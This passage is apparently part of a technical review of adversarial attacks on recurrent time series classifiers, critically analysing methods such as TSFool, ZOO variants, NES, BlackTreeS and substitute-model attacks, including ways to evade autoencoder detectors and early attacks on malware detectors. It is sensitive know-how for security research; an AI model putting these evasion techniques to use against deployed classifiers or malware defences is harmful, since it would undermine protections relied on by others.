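Wang and colleagues attacked LSTMs directly with TSFool, a method they presented at a conference in 2024. It exploits mistakes the LSTM already makes. The network mislabels some series that closely resemble others of their true class. TSFool searches between such a series and a correctly labelled neighbour for the point where the network's label changes, although a person would see the same class on both sides.

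In the wristband example, TSFool would start from a window of ordinary-looking walking that the network labels "sitting". It would then pick the most similar walking window that the network labels correctly and gradually change it towards the mislabelled one until the network mislabels it too.

To find guides, Wang and colleagues need a second opinion on which class a series resembles. They get it from a simplified copy of the LSTM called a weighted finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves between them with fixed probabilities. They build it as follows:

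1. They divide the range of possible readings into narrow intervals. Each is a tenth as wide as the average distance between neighbouring readings.
2. They run the LSTM on the test set and record its output after every reading. Outputs with the same leading labels and roughly the same confidence become one state of the automaton.
3. For each interval $\zeta$, they count how often a reading in that interval took the LSTM from one state to another. Dividing the counts by their totals gives a matrix of probabilities $E_\zeta$.
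4. They also count how often each state went with each label, which gives an output matrix $O$.

The automaton labels a new series by multiplying these matrices in order:

$$p = s_0 \, E_{\zeta_1} E_{\zeta_2} \cdots E_{\zeta_T} \, O$$

Here $s_0$ puts all the probability on the starting state, and $\zeta_t$ is the interval that contains reading $t$. Wang and colleagues give an example with three readings, three states and two labels. The state probabilities are (1/4, 0, 3/4) after the first reading, (7/16, 7/16, 1/8) after the second and (1/32, 39/64, 23/64) after the third. The output matrix turns the last of these into 73/256, or 29%, for one label and 71% for the other.

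Wang and colleagues expect the automaton to group series by their visible shape, as a person would, because it treats nearly equal readings as identical. They use a series as a guide if the automaton labels it correctly and the LSTM does not.

The next step is to interpolate. If $x$ is the correctly labelled series and $x_v$ is the guide, TSFool tests points on the line between them:

$$x(\lambda) = x + \lambda (x_v - x), \qquad 0 \leq \lambda \leq 1$$

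The label is right at $\lambda = 0$ and wrong at $\lambda = 1$. TSFool finds two neighbouring points with different labels, tests new points between them, and repeats until the gap is very small. It then takes the last point with the correct label and adds one more small step in the same direction, which should be enough to flip the label. This step leaves some randomly chosen readings unchanged, so different random choices produce a batch of slightly different attacks from the same pair of series.

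TSFool uses no gradients, so the dispute over whether an attacker can differentiate a recurrent network does not affect it. But it does need the LSTM's output after every reading. If the network accepts series of any length, the attacker can get these outputs by submitting shortened versions. Otherwise, the attacker has to read the hidden states and apply the output layer to them, which requires access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues therefore call the method grey-box, but they compare it mainly with white-box attacks.

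They also propose a new measure of how well an attacked series blends in, the Camouflage Coefficient. For a series $x^*$ of true class $i$ that the network now assigns to class $j$, it is

$$C(x^*) = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j},$$

where $m_i$ is the average of all test series in class $i$, and $d_i$ is their average distance from $m_i$. Below 1, the attacked series is still relatively closer to its true class. Above 1, it is closer to the class the network chose, and Wang and colleagues regard the attack as partly failed, since the new label is no longer surprising.

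The measure works best when the series in a class line up in time. Walking windows don't line up, because each can begin at a different point in a stride. Averaging many of them would largely cancel out the peaks and troughs, so the "typical" walking window would be nearly flat, like a sitting window.

### TSFool's results

Wang and colleagues trained one LSTM for each of ten UCR datasets and compared TSFool with nine other attacks at their default settings. Two of the nine, FGSM and PGD, appeared in the last section. Auto-Attack combines several attacks so that the user doesn't have to tune them. DeepFool moves the series towards the nearest boundary between labels, JSMA changes the most influential readings first, and C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only the victim model's predicted labels. The transfer attack reuses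 the perturbed series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed against their residual network.

| Attack | Success rate | Size of change | Camouflage Coefficient | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.0804 | 0.0018 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.9938 | 0.1327 |
| Auto-Attack | 80.11% | 22.55% | 0.9745 | 0.1824 |
| DeepFool | 81.58% | 21.45% | 1.0107 | 0.0276 |
| JSMA | 83.53% | 15.06% | 0.9476 | 1.0287 |
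| C&W | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.9372 | 3.2016 |
| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 3.04% | 0.8788 | 9.0399 |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 3.86% | 0.8872 | 12.3068 |
| Transfer | 19.54% | 7.68% | 1.2010 | not reported |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.8147 | 0.0230 |

Wang and colleagues measure the size of the perturbation relative to the input range. They take the difference between the highest and lowest test-set values at each time step, add these differences up over the series, and divide the size of the perturbation by the total. The averages leave out each attack's best and worst dataset.

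Several of the perturbations were far too large to call slight. FGSM, PGD and Auto-Attack all had a budget of 0.3, whatever the range of the data. FGSM's perturbation came to 71.52% of the input range on one dataset, and JSMA's reached 215.51% on another. A series changed by twice the range of the data is unlikely to keep its original meaning, so a wrong label is weak evidence of a flaw in the network. C&W, by contrast, ran for only ten iterations, the library's default, and a longer search might have done better than 69.90%.

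The rows with small changes are more informative. Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, TSFool and C&W changed the series by 3% to 5% of the range and succeeded 70% to 88% of the time, so even fairly small perturbations easily fooled these LSTMs.

The victim models were not especially accurate, scoring from 63.92% to 96.50%. Six of the ten datasets contain outlines of finger bones, traced from X-ray images and converted into sequences, rather than sensor data. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of TSFool on a two-channel dataset of atrial fibrillation recordings. It succeeded on all 20 inputs it generated, compared with 80% for FGSM and PGD on the 15 test series.

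### What counts as a success

The results for individual datasets suggest that much of TSFool's lead comes from how successes are counted. In this table, "best other attack" is the highest rate among the nine competing attacks, and the last column gives results for a version of TSFool that attacks every test series.

| Dataset | Labels | LSTM's accuracy | Best other attack | TSFool | TSFool, every series |
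|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 2 | 74.00% | 74.00% | 94.29% | 92.00% |
| GunPoint | 2 | 93.33% | 93.33% | 100.00% | 90.67% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 2 | 96.50% | 96.50% | 83.53% | 87.56% |
| DistalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 2 | 73.19% | 73.55% | 93.64% | 93.48% |
| MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect | 2 | 63.92% | 63.92% | 81.75% | 91.07% |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect | 2 | 78.69% | 78.69% | 85.56% | 80.41% |
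| CBF | 3 | 75.11% | 87.11% | 75.69% | 73.78% |
| DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 3 | 78.42% | 97.84% | 87.86% | 84.89% |
| MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 3 | 64.29% | 82.47% | 88.33% | 84.42% |
| ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup | 3 | 89.76% | 96.10% | 87.14% | 60.98% |

On five of the six datasets with two labels, the best other attack's score equals the LSTM's original accuracy, and on the sixth it is higher by one series. The likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues used the attacks to try to change whatever label the LSTM gave, right or wrong, and then counted how many series ended up with a wrong one. With two labels, changing a wrong label makes it right, so an attack that changes every label ends with as many errors as there were correct answers at the start. With three labels, a wrong label can change to another wrong label, so scores can rise above the original accuracy, as they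 do on all four of those datasets.

If this is right, 63.92% is the highest possible score on MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect. Auto-Attack reached this ceiling on four of the six two-label datasets, although it made large changes to the series. TSFool has no such ceiling because it starts only from series that the LSTM labels correctly. It beat all nine competitors on five of the two-label datasets, but on only one of the three-label datasets, where the ceiling does not apply.

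Wang and colleagues discuss another objection, that TSFool chooses which series to attack while the other methods have to attack all of them. They reply that every method starts from the same test set, that finding vulnerable series is part of what TSFool contributes, and that sharing its list would give the other methods an ability they don't have. They still tested the other methods on the series TSFool chose. Auto-Attack's success rate rose from 80.11% to 84.29% and C&W's from 69.90% to 81.15%, while Boundary Attack's fell from 79.01% to 39.32%. TSFool stayed ahead, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank from 4.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

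The version of TSFool that attacks every series addresses the objection more directly. It pairs each test series with the nearest guide and succeeds on 83.93% of them, a simple average over all ten datasets. JSMA's rate, calculated the same way, is 83.00%, so TSFool's lead is less than one point. The average change also grows to 10.71% of the input range, about twice that of the original TSFool, because many series have no guide close by.

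Even the 83.93% figure includes series that were misclassified without an attack. On MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect, the success rate is 91.07%, but the LSTM classified only 63.92% of the series correctly before the attack. At least 27 percentage points of that rate must therefore come from series it had already misclassified.

The reply is reasonable for a developer who wants to find a classifier's weak spots, wherever they are. It is less convincing as an estimate of what an attacker can do, because an attacker who wants a particular walking window classified as "sitting" cannot swap it for one that happens to lie near a guide.

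TSFool's success rates are also based on fewer independent cases than the number of inputs implies. The GunPoint LSTM mislabelled only 10 of its 150 test series, so the 80 inputs behind the 100% success rate came from at most ten guides. The number of inputs is a multiple of 20 on every dataset, which suggests that TSFool made 20 variants of each pair. If so, the GunPoint inputs came from only four guides. On the atrial fibrillation data, where the LSTM made three mistakes, all 20 inputs may have come from a single pair.

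### Would anyone notice?

Wang and colleagues showed attacked heartbeats from ECG200 to 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60. In the first part, each volunteer saw seven series generated by TSFool. Each series was drawn once among normal series of its true class and once among normal series of the class the LSTM had predicted, and volunteers said where it fitted better. The true class received 258 votes and the wrong class 164, with 33 undecided. The true class received more votes than the wrong class on five of the seven series.

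On one of the other two, 48 of the 65 volunteers thought the attacked heartbeat fitted the wrong class better. The attack may have changed what the signal looks like as well as how the LSTM labels it, in which case the result is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. The votes are not enough to decide this, because the correct label for a heartbeat depends on the patient.

The second part compared TSFool with PGD. Volunteers saw two attacked versions of the same heartbeat and chose the one that better fitted the true class. TSFool's version got more votes on all seven series, 396 to 45 in total. But PGD's perturbations on this dataset were about twice as large as TSFool's (9.22% of the input range against 4.41%), so the result is not surprising. Comparing TSFool with C&W, which also changed the series by 4.41%, would have tested the Camouflage Coefficient more fairly. Neither part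 tested whether volunteers could spot an attacked heartbeat among normal ones, which is what an attacker would worry about.

In tests with automatic anomaly detectors, one based on an LSTM flagged 71% of PGD's inputs, compared with 34% of C&W's and 32% of TSFool's. C&W and TSFool both make small perturbations, and choosing one over the other hardly affects detection.

### Recurrent victims since 2025

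Recent studies include recurrent networks more often, usually alongside other models under attack. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) applies FGSM and PGD to daily electricity profiles, using an LSTM and a Transformer as anomaly detectors. Both attacks compute the perturbation from a gradient that depends on the detector's weights, so they perturb the same day's profile differently for each detector.

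Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, tried to make attacks harder to detect. Their victims were a convolutional network, a Transformer, a state-space model and RNNAttention, which adds to a recurrent network a mechanism for weighting different time steps. The attacker also trains a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell attacked series from normal ones. At each step, the attack then tries to fool both:

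$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x \left[ \ell(x^k, y) - \alpha \log D(x^k) \right] \right)$$

Here $D$ is the discriminator's output, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight concealment gets. Sokerin and colleagues first train the discriminator on strong, obvious perturbations. They then reduce the perturbations' strength by 20% at a time and continue training until the discriminator's accuracy falls to 90% or below. This teaches it to recognise attacks that would have been too weak for it to learn from at the start.

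In tests on six UCR datasets, the attack balanced fooling the classifier and avoiding detection better than the standard attacks did. The $\varepsilon$ in its formula is the size of one step, not a limit on the total change. Without a projection step, ten iterations can move a reading by up to $10\varepsilon$, so this $\varepsilon$ is not comparable to a PGD budget. The attacker also trained the discriminator and can compute its gradients, which makes it easier to fool than a detector the attacker has never seen.

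Baronov and colleagues looked for a way to avoid calculating gradients for every new series. Their generator, the one compared with FGSM in the last section, learns from a frozen copy of the victim. During training it proposes a perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G(x)),$$

and adjusts its own weights so that the victim becomes more likely to choose the other of the two labels. The tanh keeps every change within the budget and lets the gradient pass through. In the attack itself, the sign function takes its place, so that every reading moves by the full $\varepsilon$.

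The attack is presented as suitable for a black-box setting, but the main version needs the victim's gradients throughout the generator's training. A second version needs them only at the start, when the attacker runs iterative FGSM once on a set of series and stores the perturbations. The attacker then trains the generator to imitate those perturbations. In both versions, the trained generator perturbs a new series in a single pass, without further gradients from the victim. An attacker who briefly has full access to a model can therefore keep attacking it after losing that access.

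## How often do attackers succeed without seeing inside the model?

Many attackers will never see a model's weights. If a company runs the wristband's classifier on a server, a customer can submit a window and receive a label, perhaps with a probability for each activity, but cannot run a backward pass to compute the gradient. An attacker can still estimate the gradient by submitting slightly changed windows and comparing the outputs, or can use a transfer attack, which crafts adversarial windows on a substitute model and submits them to the server.

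The first approach depends on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. Score-based attacks use the predicted probabilities, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) calls the decision-based setting the most realistic, but notes that these attacks often need tens of thousands of very similar queries.

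### Estimating the gradient from queries

The simplest method is to change one input value, see how the output responds, and move on to the next value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used it against image classifiers:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(X + h e_i) - \ell(X - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ picks out value $i$, and $h$ is a small step. The attacker can calculate the loss $\ell$ from the probabilities the model returns. Estimating the gradient for each value takes two queries. The image classifier Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient for a few values, update those, and go on to others. On image networks, their attack did about as well as the white-box C&W attack.

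Signals are much smaller. A full gradient for the wristband window's 384 readings takes 768 queries. A program can send those to a server quickly, but if each query had to be a real 2.56-second movement, one gradient would take about 33 minutes.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values at once. Their method, called natural evolution strategies (NES), draws $n$ random directions $u_i$ from a Gaussian distribution and queries the model a short distance $\sigma$ away on both sides:

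$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ P(y \mid X + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid X - \sigma u_i) \right] u_i$$

$P(y \mid X)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$. The attacker then runs PGD with $\hat{g}$ in place of the true gradient. Two related methods differ mainly in how they choose directions. SPSA moves each value randomly up or down by the same amount, and AutoZOOM draws directions from the surface of a sphere.

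Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder the attack becomes as the model reveals less. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who sees only the predicted label starts from an image that already has the desired label and moves it towards the original image. To tell whether a step helps, the attacker adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the model still returns the desired label. One image service charged $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with all the probabilities and $6,500 with only the label.

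SimBA needs probabilities but does not estimate a gradient. In the version Sokerin and colleagues used, it picks a reading at random, raises it by a fixed step, and keeps the change if the probability of the true label falls. Otherwise it tries lowering the reading. They tested it on the same four kinds of time series classifier as their concealed attack, including a recurrent one, and found that it needed too many iterations on some. They measured most SimBA attacks after at least 1,300 iterations, compared with 40 for the gradient attacks. However, the changes were so random that it was hard to train their discriminator to recognize an attacked series.

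### Changing one reading or all of them

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* that changing all the readings at once works badly on recurrent networks. They illustrate the problem with the function $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, whose gradient, $(x_2, x_1)$, is $(3, 2)$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$.

Suppose the attacker raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by the same tiny amount $\eta$. The first change adds $3\eta$ to $f$ and the second subtracts $2\eta$, so the attacker sees a rise of $\eta$ and cannot tell which input caused it. The joint estimate divides this total rise by each input's change, which gives $(1, -1)$. The second entry has the wrong sign, so an attacker who wanted to raise $f$ would lower $x_2$, which reduces $f$.

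| Inputs changed | Estimate for $x_1$ | Estimate for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ up, $x_2$ down | 1 | −1 |
| Both up | 5 | 5 |
| Average of these two estimates | 3 | 2 |
| One at a time | 3 | 2 |

Both changing one input at a time and averaging the two joint estimates give the correct gradient. The error comes from trying too few directions and has little to do with multiplication, since the linear function $3x_1 + 2x_2$ produces the same table.

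Estimates of the derivatives can have large errors when a series has many readings. For example, if a series has 945 readings whose derivatives are all the same size, and the attacker tries 100 random up-and-down patterns, the typical error in each estimate is about three times the derivative itself. About 63% of the estimated signs are still correct, which can be enough for an attack that repeats the estimate many times.

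Ding and colleagues expect joint estimates to be worse on recurrent and self-attention networks, because these networks multiply variables together and can have very large gradients. Convolutional networks behave more like linear functions. In support, they prove an upper limit on the optimisation error that grows with the number of inputs and the largest gradient. But an upper limit shows only how bad the error could be. They also compared estimated gradients with the true ones for a bidirectional recurrent network (BiRNN), which reads the series both forwards and backwards, for a convolutional network, and for DynamicConv, which they class as a self-attention model:

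| Measure | Readings changed | BiRNN | CNN | DynamicConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding the 50 largest gradients | One at a time | 96.1% | 92.2% | 96.4% |
| | All at once | 76.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Average error of the estimate | One at a time | 0.060 | 0.388 | 0.091 |
| | All at once | 0.138 | 0.891 | 0.414 |

For all three models, changing one reading at a time gave clearly more accurate estimates than changing the readings jointly. The joint estimate's error was 2.3 times that of the separate estimates for both the recurrent and the convolutional network, so estimation error alone does not explain why query attacks succeed less often on recurrent networks.

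### Training a substitute model

To build a substitute, the attacker submits a set of time series to the victim model, records its outputs, and trains their own model using those outputs as labels. Because the attacker has the substitute's weights, they can run any white-box attack on it without querying the victim again, except perhaps once to check the result.

The attack works only if the substitute and victim models respond to changes in the input in similar ways. Baronov and colleagues advise training the substitute on the victim's training data and, ideally, using a similar architecture, but an outsider may not be able to do either. Ilyas and colleagues note that perturbations often fail to transfer when the attacker wants a particular label, since both models then have to make the same mistake.

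Transfer attacks on recurrent time series classifiers have had low success rates. The perturbations that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed on a convolutional network fooled Wang and colleagues' LSTMs 19.54% of the time. Ding and colleagues used a substitute model for targeted attacks, which succeeded on 6.8% of series against an LSTM and 2.3% against a bidirectional recurrent network, compared with 33.0% against a convolutional network. They attribute the low rates to the variety of time series classifiers, which makes it hard for one model to imitate another.

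Baronov and colleagues also report that their generator worked even when its architecture differed from the victim model's. However, they trained the generator using that victim's gradients, so this was not a transfer test, in which a generator trained against one model is used on another.

Their second version learns from stored perturbations, which they suggest could come from a black-box attack. However, weak perturbations limit the generator trained on them. This happened on the PowerCons data, where iterative FGSM changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's labels.

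### How BlackTreeS works

Ding and colleagues designed their own attack, BlackTreeS, to estimate gradients accurately without querying every reading. It also changes few readings, so that the result is harder to detect. It looks for a perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; L(X + \delta, \tilde{y}) + \lambda \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants, $L$ is the loss for that label, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each changed reading. In practice, the attack goes through these steps:

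1. It divides the series into four regions of time. It raises all the readings in one region by a small amount $\eta$, measures how much the output changes, and does the same for the other regions.
2. It keeps up to 20 of the regions with the largest effect, divides each into four, and tests the smaller regions in the same way. It continues until each region is a single time step.
3. At the 20 time steps it has found, it estimates the gradient for each channel separately.
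4. It changes those readings and checks the label. If the label is still not the desired one, it searches the modified series again.

The attack stops when it gets the desired label, finds no more influential readings, or has changed more than 100 positions.

On a series with 315 time steps and three channels, one round takes roughly 225 to 265 queries, compared with 946 for estimating every reading separately. Searching by region can miss readings that matter, because readings in the same region can push the output in opposite directions. For $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, raising both inputs by a tiny amount leaves the output almost unchanged, although raising either one alone would change it. BlackTreeS would discard that region. In the comparison of gradient estimates, the regional search had accuracies of 87.8% for the bidirectional network, 81.1% for the convolutional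 network and 84.1% for DynamicConv. It lost some accuracy but did better than changing all the readings at once.

Ding and colleagues limit the number of readings they change to evade autoencoders, a common kind of detector. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a series and then tries to rebuild it. If trained on normal series, it rebuilds unusual ones poorly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt series is a warning sign. On one dataset, they found that a perturbation needed an $L_2$ norm below 0.08 to escape detection. When they added an $L_2$ constraint to an attack, its success rate fell from 48.7% to 18.5%.

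Concentrating the perturbation on fewer readings allows each to change more for the same $L_2$ norm. A norm of 0.08 allows each reading to move by 0.0026 when spread evenly over 945 readings, and by 0.018, seven times as much, when spread evenly over 19. Ding and colleagues suggest a gain of about fifty times, apparently because they divide the norm by the number of readings instead of by the square root of that number.

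The published algorithm also differs from the stated goal in how it applies the budget. In each round, it limits the estimated gradient to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then multiplies it by a step size, but it does not limit the total change over all rounds. Repeated changes to a reading could therefore add up to more than $\varepsilon$ unless the step size is small enough.

### Success and detection on UWave

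Ding and colleagues tested the attacks on UWave, a collection of hand gestures recorded with an accelerometer. Each series has 315 steps and three channels, and there are eight labels. The attacks were targeted, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The five victims included a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a convolutional design for sequences. FGSM and PGD had full access to the model. These are the success rates:

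| Attack | BiRNN | LSTM | CNN | TCN | DynamicConv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15.9% | 11.4% | 43.2% | 23.9% | 35.2% | 25.9% |
| PGD | 22.7% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| Substitute | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| NES | 1.1% | 5.7% | 17.1% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| SPSA | 14.8% | 19.3% | 98.9% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| AutoZOOM | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 56.8% | 67.1% | 52.3% |
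| BlackTreeS | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100.0% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 57.5% |

BlackTreeS had the highest success rate against every victim model, tying with AutoZOOM on the convolutional network. On the LSTM, it beat AutoZOOM by eight percentage points, or seven of the 88 test series. More accurate gradients evidently had limited benefit, since even PGD, which used the exact gradient, reached only 21.6% on the LSTM.

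NES did far worse than SPSA, although the two methods are closely related and NES had reached a 99.2% success rate on an image classifier. Both used 100 random directions here. The low rates may be due more to how Ding and colleagues configured NES than to the limits of the method.

The next table gives the share of attacked series that the autoencoder detected. Low figures are better for the attacker:

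| Attack | BiRNN | LSTM | CNN | TCN | DynamicConv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.0% | 37.5% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 68.6% |
| PGD | 20.5% | 27.3% | 95.5% | 72.7% | 83.0% | 59.8% |
| Substitute | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| NES | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SPSA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| AutoZOOM | 90.9% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 91.8% |
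| BlackTreeS | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 21.6% | 28.4% | 14.3% |

BlackTreeS has its clearest advantage when an attack must both fool the classifier and escape the autoencoder detector. Against the LSTM, AutoZOOM did both on at most 9.1% of series, because the detector caught the rest. BlackTreeS did both on at least 20.5%, even if every series the detector caught had fooled the LSTM.

The low detection rates come partly from which readings the attack changes, as well as from how few it changes. When Ding and colleagues chose the same number of readings at random instead of by tree search, the average detection rate on UWave rose from 14.3% to 49.8%, and the success rate fell from 57.5% to 27.5%.

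They also plotted the changes BlackTreeS made to one gesture. It changed readings near the beginning and the end when attacking the bidirectional network, but mostly in the middle when attacking the convolutional network and DynamicConv. The first pattern makes sense because the bidirectional network reads the series in both directions, finishing once at the end and once at the beginning. If it forgets distant readings, those at the two ends will have the most influence. One plotted example is too little to confirm this.

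The two other datasets, Climate and Eye, gave higher averages. Both have series of 200 steps, with one channel and three labels in Climate and 14 channels and two labels in Eye.

| Dataset | BlackTreeS: success | BlackTreeS: detected | Random positions: success | Random positions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 57.5% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| Climate | 70.3% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
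| Eye | 93.8% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 53.5% |

Fewer labels probably explain part of the difference, since only one of seven possible mistakes on UWave counts as a success. The averages also combine all five networks and may hide large differences between them. On UWave, the average success rate is more than twice the LSTM's.

### Query attacks on LSTM hybrids

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022) adapted ZOO to time series in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*. They attacked two networks that combine an LSTM with convolutional layers, MLSTM-FCN and MALSTM-FCN (the second with an attention mechanism), and one with no recurrent part, FCN. They trained these on recordings of spoken Arabic, brain activity (EEG), human activities and driving manoeuvres, in ten combinations of network and dataset, seven of which included an LSTM. They attacked each test series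 once for every wrong label, which came to 14,735 attacks on the activity data but only 126 on the EEG data.

The sizes of typical inputs suggest that queries are a smaller problem for multivariate time series than for images. A UWave gesture has 945 readings, compared with the 268,203 values in an image for Inception-v3. Some researchers argue that queries are a bigger problem for multivariate time series because the series contain more values.

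Their first change is to the step $h$, which ZOO sets to 0.0001. Changing a value by this little often had no measurable effect on the output, so the estimated gradient was zero and the attack made no progress. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU function, which outputs zero for all negative inputs. Rounding could have the same effect when the model gives its predicted label a probability close to 1. With a fixed step, success rates rose sharply when they increased $h$ above 0.0001, then changed little up to 10.

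Their adaptive version, Ada-ZOO, starts with a large step and reduces it whenever the estimate is exactly zero. They give the sequence 6, 4, 2, 0.0001 as an example, but their settings list a starting value of 0.1. A larger step can detect an effect that doesn't show up close to the original reading. The final perturbation can still be small, but the queries used to find it may look very strange to anyone monitoring the server.

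The sparse variant, ZOO-L0, starts from a successful perturbation, sets its smallest change to zero, and reruns the attack on the remaining readings. If the attack still succeeds and the $L_2$ norm is no more than 1.1 times the original, it removes the next smallest change, and so on. The final perturbation has fewer changes, though not necessarily the fewest possible.

The weighted variant, ZOO-MWU, spends its queries on the most promising readings. It keeps a running average $v_i$ of the gradient estimates for each reading and turns it into a score:

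$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha v_i)}$$

With their setting of $\alpha = -0.1$, a larger average gives a higher score, and the attack next tests the reading with the highest score. When attacking many series, it also favours the positions it changed most in earlier successes. The method squares the changes, so if one success changed two readings by 1 and 3, the second position would receive nine times as much additional weight as the first. This should help if a network is consistently sensitive to certain positions, as an LSTM that mostly uses the last readings would be.

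The table shows averages over all ten combinations. The last two columns compare each attack with ordinary ZOO:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Readings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 50% | – | – |
| AutoZOOM | 60% | fewer | more |
| Adaptive step | 72% | 25% fewer | 29% fewer |
| Sparse | 71% | 15% fewer | 38% fewer |
| Weighted | 74% | 11% fewer | 33% fewer |
| Sparse and weighted, with adaptive step | 76% | 29% fewer | 64% fewer |

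The adaptive step alone raises the success rate by 22 points, and the other two ideas together add only four. Much of ordinary ZOO's weakness on these networks therefore came from a step size chosen for images. Shen and colleagues stopped each attempt at 2,000 queries, and no attack averaged more than about 700 for any combination. By comparison, NES typically needed 11,550 queries on images.

For most results, Shen and colleagues print only averages and plot the individual combinations of model and dataset. They report that ordinary ZOO worked best on the two hybrids trained on spoken Arabic and on MLSTM-FCN trained on EEG data, where it succeeded about 75% of the time. All of these models contain an LSTM. ZOO did much worse on six other combinations, including all three without a recurrent part. Adding an LSTM therefore did not reliably protect the classifier. These results do not give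 a success rate for a purely recurrent network, because an attacker may fool a hybrid mainly through its convolutional layers.

The targeted rates are harder to interpret because the loss in the paper doesn't match the stated goal. Shen and colleagues describe their goal as a particular wrong label, but the loss only pushes the probability of the true label below that of the most likely wrong label. An attack using this loss would be optimized to cause any misclassification.

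### Early results on malware classifiers

Some of the first black-box attacks on recurrent networks targeted malware detectors that read the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms* (Hu and Tan, 2017) tested six LSTM variants, which detected between 90.7% and 93.5% of the malware in the test set before the attack and between 0.5% and 12.0% afterwards. The dataset contained only 180 programs, about 36 of them in the test set.

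In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) used a GRU as the substitute model and 18,000 malware samples. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against a simple recurrent network and another GRU, 99.99% against an LSTM and 93.48% against a bidirectional LSTM. It also reached 100% against a convolutional network, but only about 70% against two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. The researchers trained all the target models themselves because they had no access to a commercial detector of this kind.

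A follow-up, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018), reduced the number of queries and included attacks that used only the predicted label. These also worked against recurrent networks.

These rates are much higher than the 6.8% achieved by attacks built on a substitute model against the LSTM on UWave, but the tasks are very different. A malware detector has only two labels, and the attacker wants only one kind of mistake. Requests to an operating system are also discrete symbols, so no budget like $\varepsilon$ limits how far each one can move. The results show that perturbations can transfer between recurrent networks, but not how often small changes to a sensor signal would transfer.

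### Black-box attacks since 2025

Recent work still uses these methods, but often on other kinds of model. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) applies ZOO and SimBA to foundation models. It adapts SimBA to signals by letting each step add a slow wave or a short burst instead of changing a single reading. This could also suit recurrent classifiers, since a smooth change may look more natural than isolated jumps.

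*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) compares BlackTreeS with other attacks on artificial data. On one dataset, BlackTreeS succeeded 74.0% of the time and PGD 84.6%. On another, the rates were 51.8% for BlackTreeS and 50.2% for PGD. Random changes succeeded on less than 3% of series in both datasets, so adding noise alone does not explain the attacks' success. These figures allow a comparison between the attacks but do not establish success rates for recurrent networks.

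*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses a recurrent network, SegRNN, as the substitute for attacking three other forecasting models, FreTS, TimesNet and iTransformer. On one group of datasets, perturbations computed on SegRNN with FGSM raised the three models' average squared error by 5.7%, from 0.419 to 0.442. PGD, usually the stronger attack when the attacker has full access, raised it by only 4.1%, possibly because it fits the perturbation more closely to the substitute and less of the effect carries over to other models. Since these models predict future values and do not assign labels, the increases cannot be converted into attack success rates.

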